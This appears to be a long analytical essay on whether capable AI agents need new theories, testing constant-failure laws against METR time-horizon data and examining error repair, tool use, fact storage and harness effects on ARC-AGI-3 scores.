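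Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, told Communications of the ACM that AI needs theories of what intelligence is, which designs can produce it, and how an intelligent system can operate successfully in a dangerous and open world. Researchers have some definitions and some design theories, he said, but no theory of survival. An agent that works unsupervised among websites and other agents operates in that kind of world.

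The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the magazine also interviewed, thinks probability theory and decision theory already give AI fairly general foundations. The two views are compatible if these theories describe how an agent should choose but don't predict how a trained network will behave when something unexpected happens.

Dietterich and Barak support Zhou's pluralism more than his forecast that more capable AI will need more theories. Both divide theory by the question a scientist asks, and those questions already arise for a small network. Greater capability may make the theory of survival more urgent, but it does not add to the list of theories.

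### Whether a unifying theory will come in time

Zhou's remaining reason is that researchers pursue conflicting goals, such as efficiency, privacy and safety, and that each goal needs its own concepts and tests. This seems to me the weakest of the three.

An aircraft designer also has to trade weight against strength and cost, but one theory of mechanics covers all the designs. Zhou himself allows that a unifying principle might be a provable frontier of trade-offs.

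That frontier is one of the three discoveries that Zhou says would prove him wrong. He suspects that finding a unifying theory would be about as hard as uniting the four fundamental forces or proving that P ≠ NP. The bar is too high partly because he requires a single law of training that is "insensitive" to the optimizer, the data and the architecture. Few good physical laws are that insensitive. Newton's second law includes the mass of the object, and the Navier–Stokes equations include the viscosity of the fluid. The equation for the two-weight network covers both lazy and rich training because it contains the starting product. A theory that included architecture as a variable might unify the field and still fail his test.

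Researchers could judge the forecast more fairly by applying the prediction test to the laws that describe today's systems and counting how many they have to replace as capability rises.

Zhou's opponents partly support him on timing. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect their theory to solve in the next decade, or by about 2036. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, as Hassabis expects, the theory will be late, and it will be mainly a theory of training. Simon's team also calls the useful results it already has "local theories".

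But theorists can merge theories quickly. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a blog post by a critic of Simon's paper, recounts one case. By about 2018 theorists had separate accounts of lazy and rich training in infinitely wide networks, but the account of rich training, mean-field theory, worked only for two-layer networks. Greg Yang then developed a framework for deep networks that includes both accounts as special cases, and Simon and colleagues date a central paper to 2021. The method for reusing learning rates comes from this framework. The critic now credits the field with cumulative progress, but still thinks it is far from an established theory of why networks generalise and which features they learn.

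Zhou also appeals to history, writing that the Wright brothers built a working aeroplane decades before fluid mechanics matured. Navier had published the general equations in 1822 and Stokes had derived them again in 1845, but when the Wrights flew in December 1903, nobody could solve them for a wing. The simpler theory, which ignored friction, wrongly predicted that a body moving steadily through air would meet no drag. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl showed that friction matters mainly in a thin boundary layer next to the surface, so engineers could use the simpler theory everywhere else.

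Zhou is right in one respect that practice came first. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures, so they built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes. Prandtl's practical theory of wings appeared only at the end of the First World War. But when more capable aircraft opened a new regime, supersonic flight, part of the theory already existed. Jakob Ackeret had published a theory of supersonic wings in 1925, 22 years before a piloted aircraft first flew faster than sound in level flight.

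Steam engines fit Zhou's timing better. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. In modern terms, Carnot's result limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

$$\text{efficiency} \le 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The temperatures are absolute, so an engine with a boiler at 150 °C (423 kelvin) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 kelvin) can convert at most 26% of the heat into work, whether it runs on steam or another fluid. Unification took more than a century, as Zhou would expect. But in the meantime engineers had worked mostly from measurements and rules of thumb. The new principle also covered engines nobody had yet built. Simon and colleagues use the same history to argue that a theory of deep learning will follow the technology.

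Zhou's best analogy is biology, though its layers are less separate than he suggests. In the early 1900s many geneticists thought Mendel's discrete factors could not produce the gradual change Darwin described. Ronald Fisher showed in 1918 that many small factors acting together would produce it, and by the 1940s biologists had joined genetics to natural selection. Ecology, however, still has its own concepts. Biologists added some theories and merged others over the same decades, so the analogy supports the idea that several theories will last, but doesn't show that their number keeps rising.

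### Theory written by AI

People wrote all of these earlier theories, but capable AI might write the next ones, and then the slow pace of past unifications would be a poor guide to the pace of future ones. Simon and colleagues discuss a version of this idea, that AI will understand itself before people do, so human theorists need not bother. They think AI working in isolation is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and they expect breakthroughs to come from scientists who work with AI.

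Mathematical work in 2026 makes the idea harder to dismiss. If OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is correct, AI can do some of the hardest work that theorists do. But the account of how a model found the proof comes from the company. A computer can check every step of a proof that has been formalised, or translated into a language it can process. This can show that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

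Even if someone proved whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, most of the local theories of fluids would remain. Engineers would still measure the friction of turbulent water in a rough pipe. A theory of agents similarly needs experiments as well as proofs, to find out which variables matter when a model works among websites, tools and other agents.

AI systems could run many of those experiments too, and faster than people can. But they would also speed up the development of new models, so new situations would arise sooner. They could fit a separate formula to each new situation with little effort, and that may be enough for a developer who needs a prediction for next month's product. AI theorists therefore weaken the assumption that unification will be slow, but they could add local theories as easily as they merge them.

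## Whether long-horizon planning needs its own theory

Long-horizon planning, the first of Zhou's three examples, would be a separate regime if long tasks followed a different law from short ones. The alternative is that one law covers tasks of every length, and the simplest candidate is a constant chance of failure at each step.

### A constant chance of failure

The formula for getting every digit of an answer right also gives the chance of completing a task of $n$ steps that a single error would ruin:

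$$S(n) = p^n$$

Here $p$ is the chance of getting each step right, whatever happened before it. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will have failed in half its runs by step 69. At 99.9%, this happens by step 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, although the agent can now do tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for this reason, short tests can make progress appear to be slowing when it isn't.

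The law also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on how good the agent is. Let $n_{80}$ and $n_{50}$ be the lengths at which it succeeds 80% and 50% of the time. Taking logarithms of $p^{n_{80}} = 0.8$ and $p^{n_{50}} = 0.5$ and dividing gives

$$\frac{n_{80}}{n_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

So every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon.

Nobody can count the steps in most real tasks, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by the time a skilled human would need. If the chance of failing is the same in each human-minute, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. On a task twice that long, it succeeds 25% of the time. For a 99% success rate, the task must be about one-seventieth as long as the half-life. Ord found that this one-parameter law fitted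 the data on AI agents about as well as a curve with two parameters. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

### How METR measures time horizons

Ord's data came from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method. METR pays specialists to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the length as the geometric mean of the specialists' times on successful attempts. Agents then attempt each task, usually six times. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%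 or 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, which the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

METR warned on 8 May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Once a model solves most of those, few failures remain for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

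The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, tested how uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans affects METR's results. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplied all the human times by the same factor would leave the ratio of two horizons unchanged, so the ratio is a better test of the law than either horizon alone.

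### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

The table compares the law with METR's estimates from its original 170 tasks. A forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), relays the 80% figures for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Law's prediction for 80% | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 30 min | 0.22 |
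| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 93 min | 0.09 |

All four models fall short of the prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close enough for noise to explain the difference, as Ord said when he proposed the law, but Claude Opus 4.5 falls short by a factor of more than three.

Measurement error probably accounts for some of that miss. In a research note of March 2026, METR explains that noise in the human times tends to lower 80% horizons, and to raise 50% horizons for the most capable models. Its rough corrections would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%. For Claude Opus 4.5, they give a 50% horizon of about 202 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 32 minutes, while the law predicts an 80% horizon of 65 minutes. But METR could not rule out a cut of 60% or a rise of 50%. With both corrections at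 those limits, the horizons would be about 116 and 40 minutes, and the law would be nearly right.

The results for Claude Mythos Preview are less informative. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a reported interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Its 80% horizon is reported as 3 hours 6 minutes, although Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours. Dividing these two figures by 0.32 gives 50% horizons of about 9.6 and 12.4 hours. Both are below 16 hours but inside the interval, so this model's results do not exclude the law.

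### Easy and hard tasks

The ratio can fall below 0.32 even if the law holds exactly for every task. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a failure rate of $\lambda$ per minute, and half are hard, with a rate ten times as high. The overall success rate is

$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\lambda t} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-10\lambda t}$$

The average success rate falls to 80% when $\lambda t$ is 0.044 and to 50% when $\lambda t$ is 0.180, a ratio of about 0.25. The agent fails the hard tasks even when they are quite short, so the average soon drops below 80%. It then drops more slowly, because most of the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The ratio matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

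Matching Claude Opus 4.5 in this way would require tasks that differ enormously in difficulty. Even a thousandfold difference between the two groups only lowers the ratio to 0.097. With a continuous range of difficulty, the extremes can be less artificial, but the spread still has to be very wide.

METR's repeated runs suggest that the chance of failure per minute varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the chance of failure per minute had been the same for all these tasks, six independent runs would have all succeeded or all failed on fewer than one task in ten. So for many tasks, the outcome depends more on whether the model can do the task at all than on luck during the run.

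Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Under Ord's law, by contrast, an agent with a half-life of one hour should succeed on 98% of two-minute tasks but only 71% of 30-minute ones. The failure rate per step could still be constant if human minutes are a poor measure of the number of steps.

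### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The scale $s$ determines the length of task an agent can manage. The shape $k$ determines how the agent's failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when $k$ is 1, falls when $k$ is below 1, and rises when $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found that $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. As models improved, $s$ changed but $k$ hardly did.

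A shape of 0.6 lowers the expected ratio to 0.15 and the prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 to 44 minutes, which is closer than 93 but still too high. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5's fitted shape was no different from the other models' and suspected noise. He also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, although their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20.

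The risk may not actually be falling. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same kind of curve even when the risk in each task is constant, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even a perfectly measured horizon curve of the usual form cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task.

Zhao's alternative is to count how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If the risk within a task is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task. This is true for easy and hard tasks alike, so it remains true after averaging over them. If the risk rises as the agent works, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour attempts carry the same total risk as one attempt at a task shorter than two hours. If the risk falls, the equivalent task is longer than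 two hours.

On METR's original tasks, the equivalent length for a typical leading model was about 1.3 hours, which suggests a rising risk. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the results also suggested a rising risk for all five leading models in that data. The evidence from the newer, larger collection is less clear. Nine of its ten leading models show a rising risk in the main analysis, but none does when the analysis excludes tasks whose human times METR had to estimate.

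I would not conclude from this that agents get worse as they go along. The paper is a preprint by one author, who relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and checked it personally. More importantly, if each task were either within a model's ability or beyond it, two runs of the same task would both succeed exactly as often as a single run. The method would then report an extremely steep rise in risk, even though no errors had accumulated. Zhao acknowledges this other reading and says we can't tell from METR's data which is right.

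Measuring task length in steps avoids the problem with human time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs by nine models on tasks that a program generated at different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a constant fraction per step, as the simplest law predicts. The other eight showed a cliff, where strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed. The researchers compared only three shapes of curve, so they could have missed a slow change in the failure rate. Steps in generated tasks are also probably more alike than steps in real work. Even so, the law does well where its assumptions are most nearly true, and the cliffs are what a separate regime would look like.

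### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues found that an agent's past influences its next step, contrary to what the constant-failure law assumes. They gave models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so that failures would come from carrying out the steps rather than working out what to do. The models became more likely to make a mistake when their context (the text a model reads before producing its next output) contained their own earlier mistakes. The difficulty of handling long texts did not fully explain this effect. Larger models also had this problem, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

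Consider a model whose error rate starts at 1% per step and rises by one percentage point with each error in its context. After $n$ steps, the expected number of errors is

$$E(n) = 1.01^n - 1$$

At first, errors occur at nearly the constant rate, with 1.7 expected in the first 100 steps instead of 1. After 300 steps, the model would be expected to have made 19 errors instead of 3, and its error rate would have risen to about 20%. A 50-step test would show almost none of this increase.

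But if a single error ruins the task, the tendency of one error to make another more likely doesn't affect the success rate, because the agent has already failed. So the number of earlier errors is a new variable only for tasks where the agent can recover from a mistake.

### Recovery, memory and replanning

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A simple mathematical model shows how the two interact. An agent on the right track makes an error in 1% of its steps. Until the error is repaired, the agent has some chance at each step of repairing it and some chance of making a further mistake that ruins the task. The chance of ruining the task is higher if the first error makes the agent more likely to make others.

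| Chance of repair per step | Chance of a ruinous mistake per step | Step by which half the runs have failed |
|---|---|---|
| None (first error ruins the task) | – | 69 |
| 10% | 1% | 830 |
| 10% | 5% | 220 |
| 30% | 5% | 500 |

An agent that usually repairs its errors can get about twelve times as far at the same error rate. If earlier errors cause new ones, as in the third row, most of that gain disappears, but faster repair restores some of it.

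In all the rows with repair, the share of surviving runs that fail at each step soon settles at a constant value. The simplest law therefore holds again on a longer timescale, with a failure rate that depends on how often the agent errs, how quickly it repairs the damage and how much an unrepaired error harms it. The law breaks down when errors neither get repaired nor end the task, because they pile up in the context and the failure rate keeps rising.

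Recovery depends on the task as well as the agent. An agent can usually fix a bug it introduces, but it can't recover a customer's records after deleting the only copy. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's caveat that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. He also notes that none involves other autonomous agents and that few require careful use of a limited resource. A horizon measured on these tasks may greatly overstate the length of task an agent can complete when errors are permanent. The harness can also affect the chance of recovery, for example by running a program's tests after every edit.

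How much an agent has to remember depends on more than the length of its task. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If a developer clears the record of what the agent has tried, the agent may repeat an old error, but keeping the record may lead to new errors because it also contains the agent's mistakes. How much the agent must remember, and for how long, could therefore be a further variable, although the experiments described here measure it less directly than they measure errors.

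Repair also doesn't help when the plan itself is wrong. GPT-5 failed all six attempts on about a third of its hardest two-hour tasks. If those failures had been only bad luck, with an even chance of success on each attempt, it would have failed all six on about 2% of the tasks. It may have chosen the same wrong approach each time, or it may have lacked a necessary skill. In the first case, it would do better if it could recognise a failing plan and replace it, but not if it merely made fewer slips.

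The newest measurements include work where choosing the plan is most of the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update for METR, in November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but judgement lagged behind coding. METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither failure seems to result from many small errors in a long sequence.

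### The three tests applied to long tasks

For the prediction test, we can use results from OpenAI's own research work. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, gives estimated success rates for the company's agents on tasks of two lengths.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Under the constant-failure law, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. That would have given 21% for the longer tasks in October, when the actual rate was 35%, and 5% in March, when it was 13%. A likely reason is that the tasks were a mixture of easy and hard ones. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

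The change over time is more regular. Raising the March rate for the shorter tasks to the power 0.53 gives the October rate. Raising the March rate for the longer tasks, 13%, to the same power gives 34%, almost exactly their actual October rate. So one change of constant accounts for the agents' large improvement at both lengths. This fits Hamilton's finding that the scale changes while the shape stays the same. But two pairs of estimates from one company are weak evidence, and the mix of tasks may also have changed.

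Constants do not carry over well from one kind of work to another. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons says horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for real research work at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks, and nine minutes at Google, compared with hours on METR's tasks. This gap is evidence that a horizon on one set of tasks cannot stand in for a horizon on another, though Naam takes it as evidence that the charts are wrong about real work. A different constant does not by itself require a different theory.

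Under the variable test, the answer is more clearly yes. Standing errors, the chance of repair and the demands on memory all matter in long tasks, and the simplest law includes none of them. But short tasks also have a number of earlier errors. It is nearly always zero, so the variable stays constant, like the balance between the layers in the two-weight network. The repair model includes both errors and repair and still covers short tasks.

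That model also partly passes the boundary test. It predicts a constant failure rate as long as agents repair their errors promptly or fail soon after making them, but not when errors linger. Researchers could check this by inserting errors into an agent's record and measuring what happens next. The model does not predict where the cliffs in the step-counting experiment should occur, and those cliffs remain the best evidence for a separate regime at long lengths.

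On present evidence, carrying out a long task needs a wider theory of errors and repair, which would include the simplest law as a special case. That theory may not cover choosing and revising the plan. Theorists can prove that an agent that does well on many multi-step tasks must contain a world model, but they can't work out from this how often the agent will choose a bad plan or notice that it has. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths and inserting errors. If agents still failed in the same way after every inserted error had been removed, poor repair would not explain their failures, and Zhou would have a stronger case for a separate theory of planning.

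## Whether tool use needs its own theory

Zhou's second example, "tool economies", covers at least three situations. In the simplest, a model calls an unchanging tool that somebody else built, such as a calculator or a database. This adds two variables, the information or computation the tool provides and the resources needed to use it. A more capable model may also write its own tools, so what it can do now depends on what it built earlier. Finally, many agents and services may depend on one another, as firms do in an economy, so each agent's results also depend on how the others respond.

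In a tool call, the model writes a command in a marked-off stretch of text, and the harness runs it and returns the result. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) defines this formally and allows the tool to have a memory, so the same command can return different results at different times. For example, reading a file returns whatever the model last saved there. The paper also distinguishes models that may issue one command per question from models that may issue commands at any point. A model limited to one command can't use the result to choose another.

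### What tools add to a model's computing power

Most language models are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. The layers do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Suppose someone repeatedly swaps pairs among five cups, and the model must immediately give each cup's final position. Computer scientists strongly suspect, but have not proved, that no circuit of this kind can do this for swap sequences of every length.

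A model that writes down the positions after each swap escapes this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that with enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which roughly means that the running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The model can still read only a limited amount of text at once. Schuurmans dealt with that limit in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) by connecting an unmodified Google model to an external memory that it could read and write. In principle, the combination can run any computer program.

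A code interpreter makes no new kind of problem solvable for a model that already has written steps and an external memory. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that tools let a model produce solutions it could otherwise almost never produce, but their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new question with $m$ random bits and repeats its answer if asked again. A model can get the answer by querying the box, but without access it has to guess and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$, or about one in a million for 20 bits. The proof is correct, but it only shows that a model can't know what it has no means of finding out. That limit doesn't apply to what a Python interpreter computes, because a model could work through the same program in writing, given enough steps.

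Their other argument, about token use, applies to real interpreters. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Checking the numbers in writing, at ten tokens each, would take 100 million. Within the 16,384 tokens that Lin and Xu allowed for each answer, the model could check about 1,600 numbers. The interpreter still has to do the work, so a full account must include its running time as well as the tokens.

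Lin and Xu also trained a model with 8 billion parameters to use Python, then gave it and a text-only model 256 attempts at each of 512 hard math problems. On 15.4% of the problems only the model with Python succeeded, and on 1.8% only the text-only model did. Python helped even with abstract problems that needed little calculation, apparently because the model used short programs to test its guesses. But when a change in training led the model to run code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, its accuracy on a set of competition problems stayed about the same. The number of tool calls is therefore a poor variable for a theory of tool use.

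### Storing facts and looking them up

For one kind of tool, the database, a fairly complete theory exists. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compared models that store facts in their weights with models that look them up. They derived the smallest possible size of a model without a database by counting. If a model has $P$ parameters that hold $b$ bits each, its weights can take at most $2^{bP}$ different settings, and it needs a different setting for every possible set of facts. For $N$ people, where attribute $a$ has $V_a$ possible values, this gives

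$$P \ge \frac{N}{b}\sum_a \log_2 V_a$$

In the experiments, each invented person had a birthplace with 7 possible values, a birth date with 16,800, an address with 213 and an occupation with 100. Picking out one of $V_a$ values takes $\log_2 V_a$ bits, so the four facts take 2.81 + 14.04 + 7.73 + 6.64 ≈ 31.2 bits. We can estimate $b$ from *Physics of Language Models*, which found that language models store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up 8 bits of computer memory. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) still uses a ceiling of about 2 bits.

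| People | Facts | Bits | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 31,200 | 15,600 |
| 1 million | 4 million | 31.2 million | 15.6 million |
| 8 billion | 32 billion | 250 billion | 125 billion |

By this estimate, a model with 125 billion parameters would have room for four facts about everyone alive and nothing else, which is 3.9 parameters per fact. The small transformers that Houliston's team trained needed about 8.1 parameters for each additional fact to recall at least 95% of the facts, so they stored only about one bit per parameter.

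The count also explains why related facts take less room. Smaller models were enough when family members shared a birthplace, address and occupation. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound proportional to $F \log F$ for $F$ facts, which grows a little faster than the number of facts. The two bounds are consistent if the number of possible answers grows with the number of facts, since picking one of a million answers takes about 20 bits and picking one of a billion takes about 30.

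With a database, the model's size no longer depends on the number of people. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can recognise which attribute the user is asking about, write a query, copy the person's name into it, and copy the returned value into its answer. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also assumes that the database always returns the right value. The database still needs 31 bits for each person, so the same arithmetic applies whether the facts are stored in the model or in the database.

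For fact storage, one theory covers both situations and passes the boundary test, because it predicts how many facts a model can hold before it needs a database. It doesn't predict how models learn to use a database. When Houliston's team trained models with database access on fewer than about 1,000 facts, the models memorised the facts and did badly with new databases. With more facts, they learned to write queries that worked for databases they had never seen. Odonnat (2026), in slides for a talk on the paper, plots this switch from memorising to querying for models with 60,000 to 600,000 parameters. At the measured rate, even the smallest of these could have memorised more than 6,000 facts, so limited capacity doesn't explain a switch near 1,000. The team compares the switch to grokking, and a theory of grokking might one day predict it.

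Experiments with larger models leave a similar gap. Houliston's team taught new facts to language models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorising the facts made the models, especially the smaller ones, worse at the unrelated task of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage. Learning to query the database instead did almost no harm. The team attributes the damage partly to limited capacity. But at the measured rate of about eight parameters per fact, the 50,000 facts in their largest set need only about 400,000 parameters, or 0.3% of the smallest model. Unless pre-training had already used up that model's capacity, the damage probably came from the way training overwrites weights.

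Agents with many tools also have to choose among them. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) divides tool use into retrieving a tool and calling it. *Chain-of-Tools* (2025), which tested a library of 999 tools, notes that larger libraries are more likely to contain similar tools, which makes the right one harder to pick. According to *FitText* (2026), errors in this choice spread to later steps. Library size is a new variable, but the law for long tasks can account for it through the error rate at each step. If an agent picks the right tool 95% of the time and cannot recover from a wrong choice, it gets through ten calls about 60% of the time.

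### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

Databases and calculators are simple enough to describe separately from the model. A harness is harder to separate, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize published scores from two harnesses on the same day in September 2026, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
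|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are each setup's best, and they come from different effort settings. When both setups use maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and summarised the conversation when it grew too long. Astra could not run code in either setup, so the comparison tests memory and provides little evidence about tools in the narrow sense.

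*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, had already criticized the benchmark's official harness. After each move in a game, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation because it sells the settings it recommends, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra also support it. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

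Astra's score differed so much between the two harnesses that no prediction from the model alone could have been close to both. One explanation is that old theories of agents omit a variable, which is how much of its earlier reasoning the model can still read at each step. If that amount used to be constant, adding it to an old theory would repair it. The other explanation is a new regime, in which an agent with a lasting memory follows a different law.

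In the table, the effort setting changed the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but by only three with the Provider Adapter. This could mean that tool use creates a new regime in which effort, one of the old variables, no longer matters. But the Provider Adapter scores were close to 100%, which left little room for extra effort to help, so the same pattern would appear even if effort still mattered on harder games.

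The prediction test gives a slightly clearer answer. It assumes that a better memory always multiplies a model's odds by the same factor, where the odds are the score divided by its shortfall from 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's odds quadrupled. If Astra's odds at maximum effort had also quadrupled, its score would have risen from 62.7% to 87%, but it actually rose to 98.6%. So the harness did not multiply both models' odds by the same factor. This is weak evidence, because the two tests used different sets of games and the score measures how efficiently a model plays relative to people, rather than its chance of success.

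A better experiment would vary memory gradually, letting a model keep none, a quarter, half or all of its earlier reasoning on games hard enough that no setting comes near 100%. If one formula that included the fraction kept fitted several models, memory would be an omitted variable. A new regime would be more likely if no such formula worked and the models followed one law with little memory and another with a lot.

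The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The criticism is fair, but the headline goes too far, because Sol reached only 38.3% even with its reasoning retained, so the model still makes a large difference. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims to have raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If that is true, a large gap between two models under one harness can nearly disappear under others.

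A theory of agents therefore has to describe the model and the harness together. That alone doesn't justify a separate theory. A theory of pipe flow also has to describe the pipe, but it is still part of fluid mechanics.

### Tools that agents write for themselves

ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run its own programs. Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened.

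When an agent writes its own tools, errors combine differently. Suppose a task requires the same calculation 20 times. An agent that does each one separately, with a 1% chance of error each time, gets all 20 right 82% of the time. If it instead writes a program that has a 1% chance of containing a fatal bug, it gets all 20 right 99% of the time, and it would do equally well on 2,000. A constant-failure law fitted to the program's 99% success rate on 20 calculations would predict 37% on 2,000. Refitting the failure rate doesn't help, because success no longer falls with the number of calculations.

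The law works again if writing the program counts as one step and running it counts as none. This way of counting makes sense because the agent takes the risk of error once, when it writes the tool, and every later use depends on whether it wrote the tool correctly. For tools of this kind, the theory of long tasks needs a better definition of a step and may not need a new law.

The same theory can't predict which tools an agent will write. One simple rule is that an agent should write a tool when it expects the tool to save more work than it takes to write. If a solver takes 2,000 tokens to write and saves 300 tokens per use, it produces a net saving from the seventh use. A factory owner does the same kind of calculation before buying a machine. But an agent in an unfamiliar game doesn't know how often it will need the solver. Whether models follow such a rule is an open question, because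 ARC Prize's observations come from individual games rather than a controlled comparison. Researchers could investigate by deleting an agent's tools partway through a task and measuring how much its performance drops and how quickly it rebuilds them.

### Markets of agents and services

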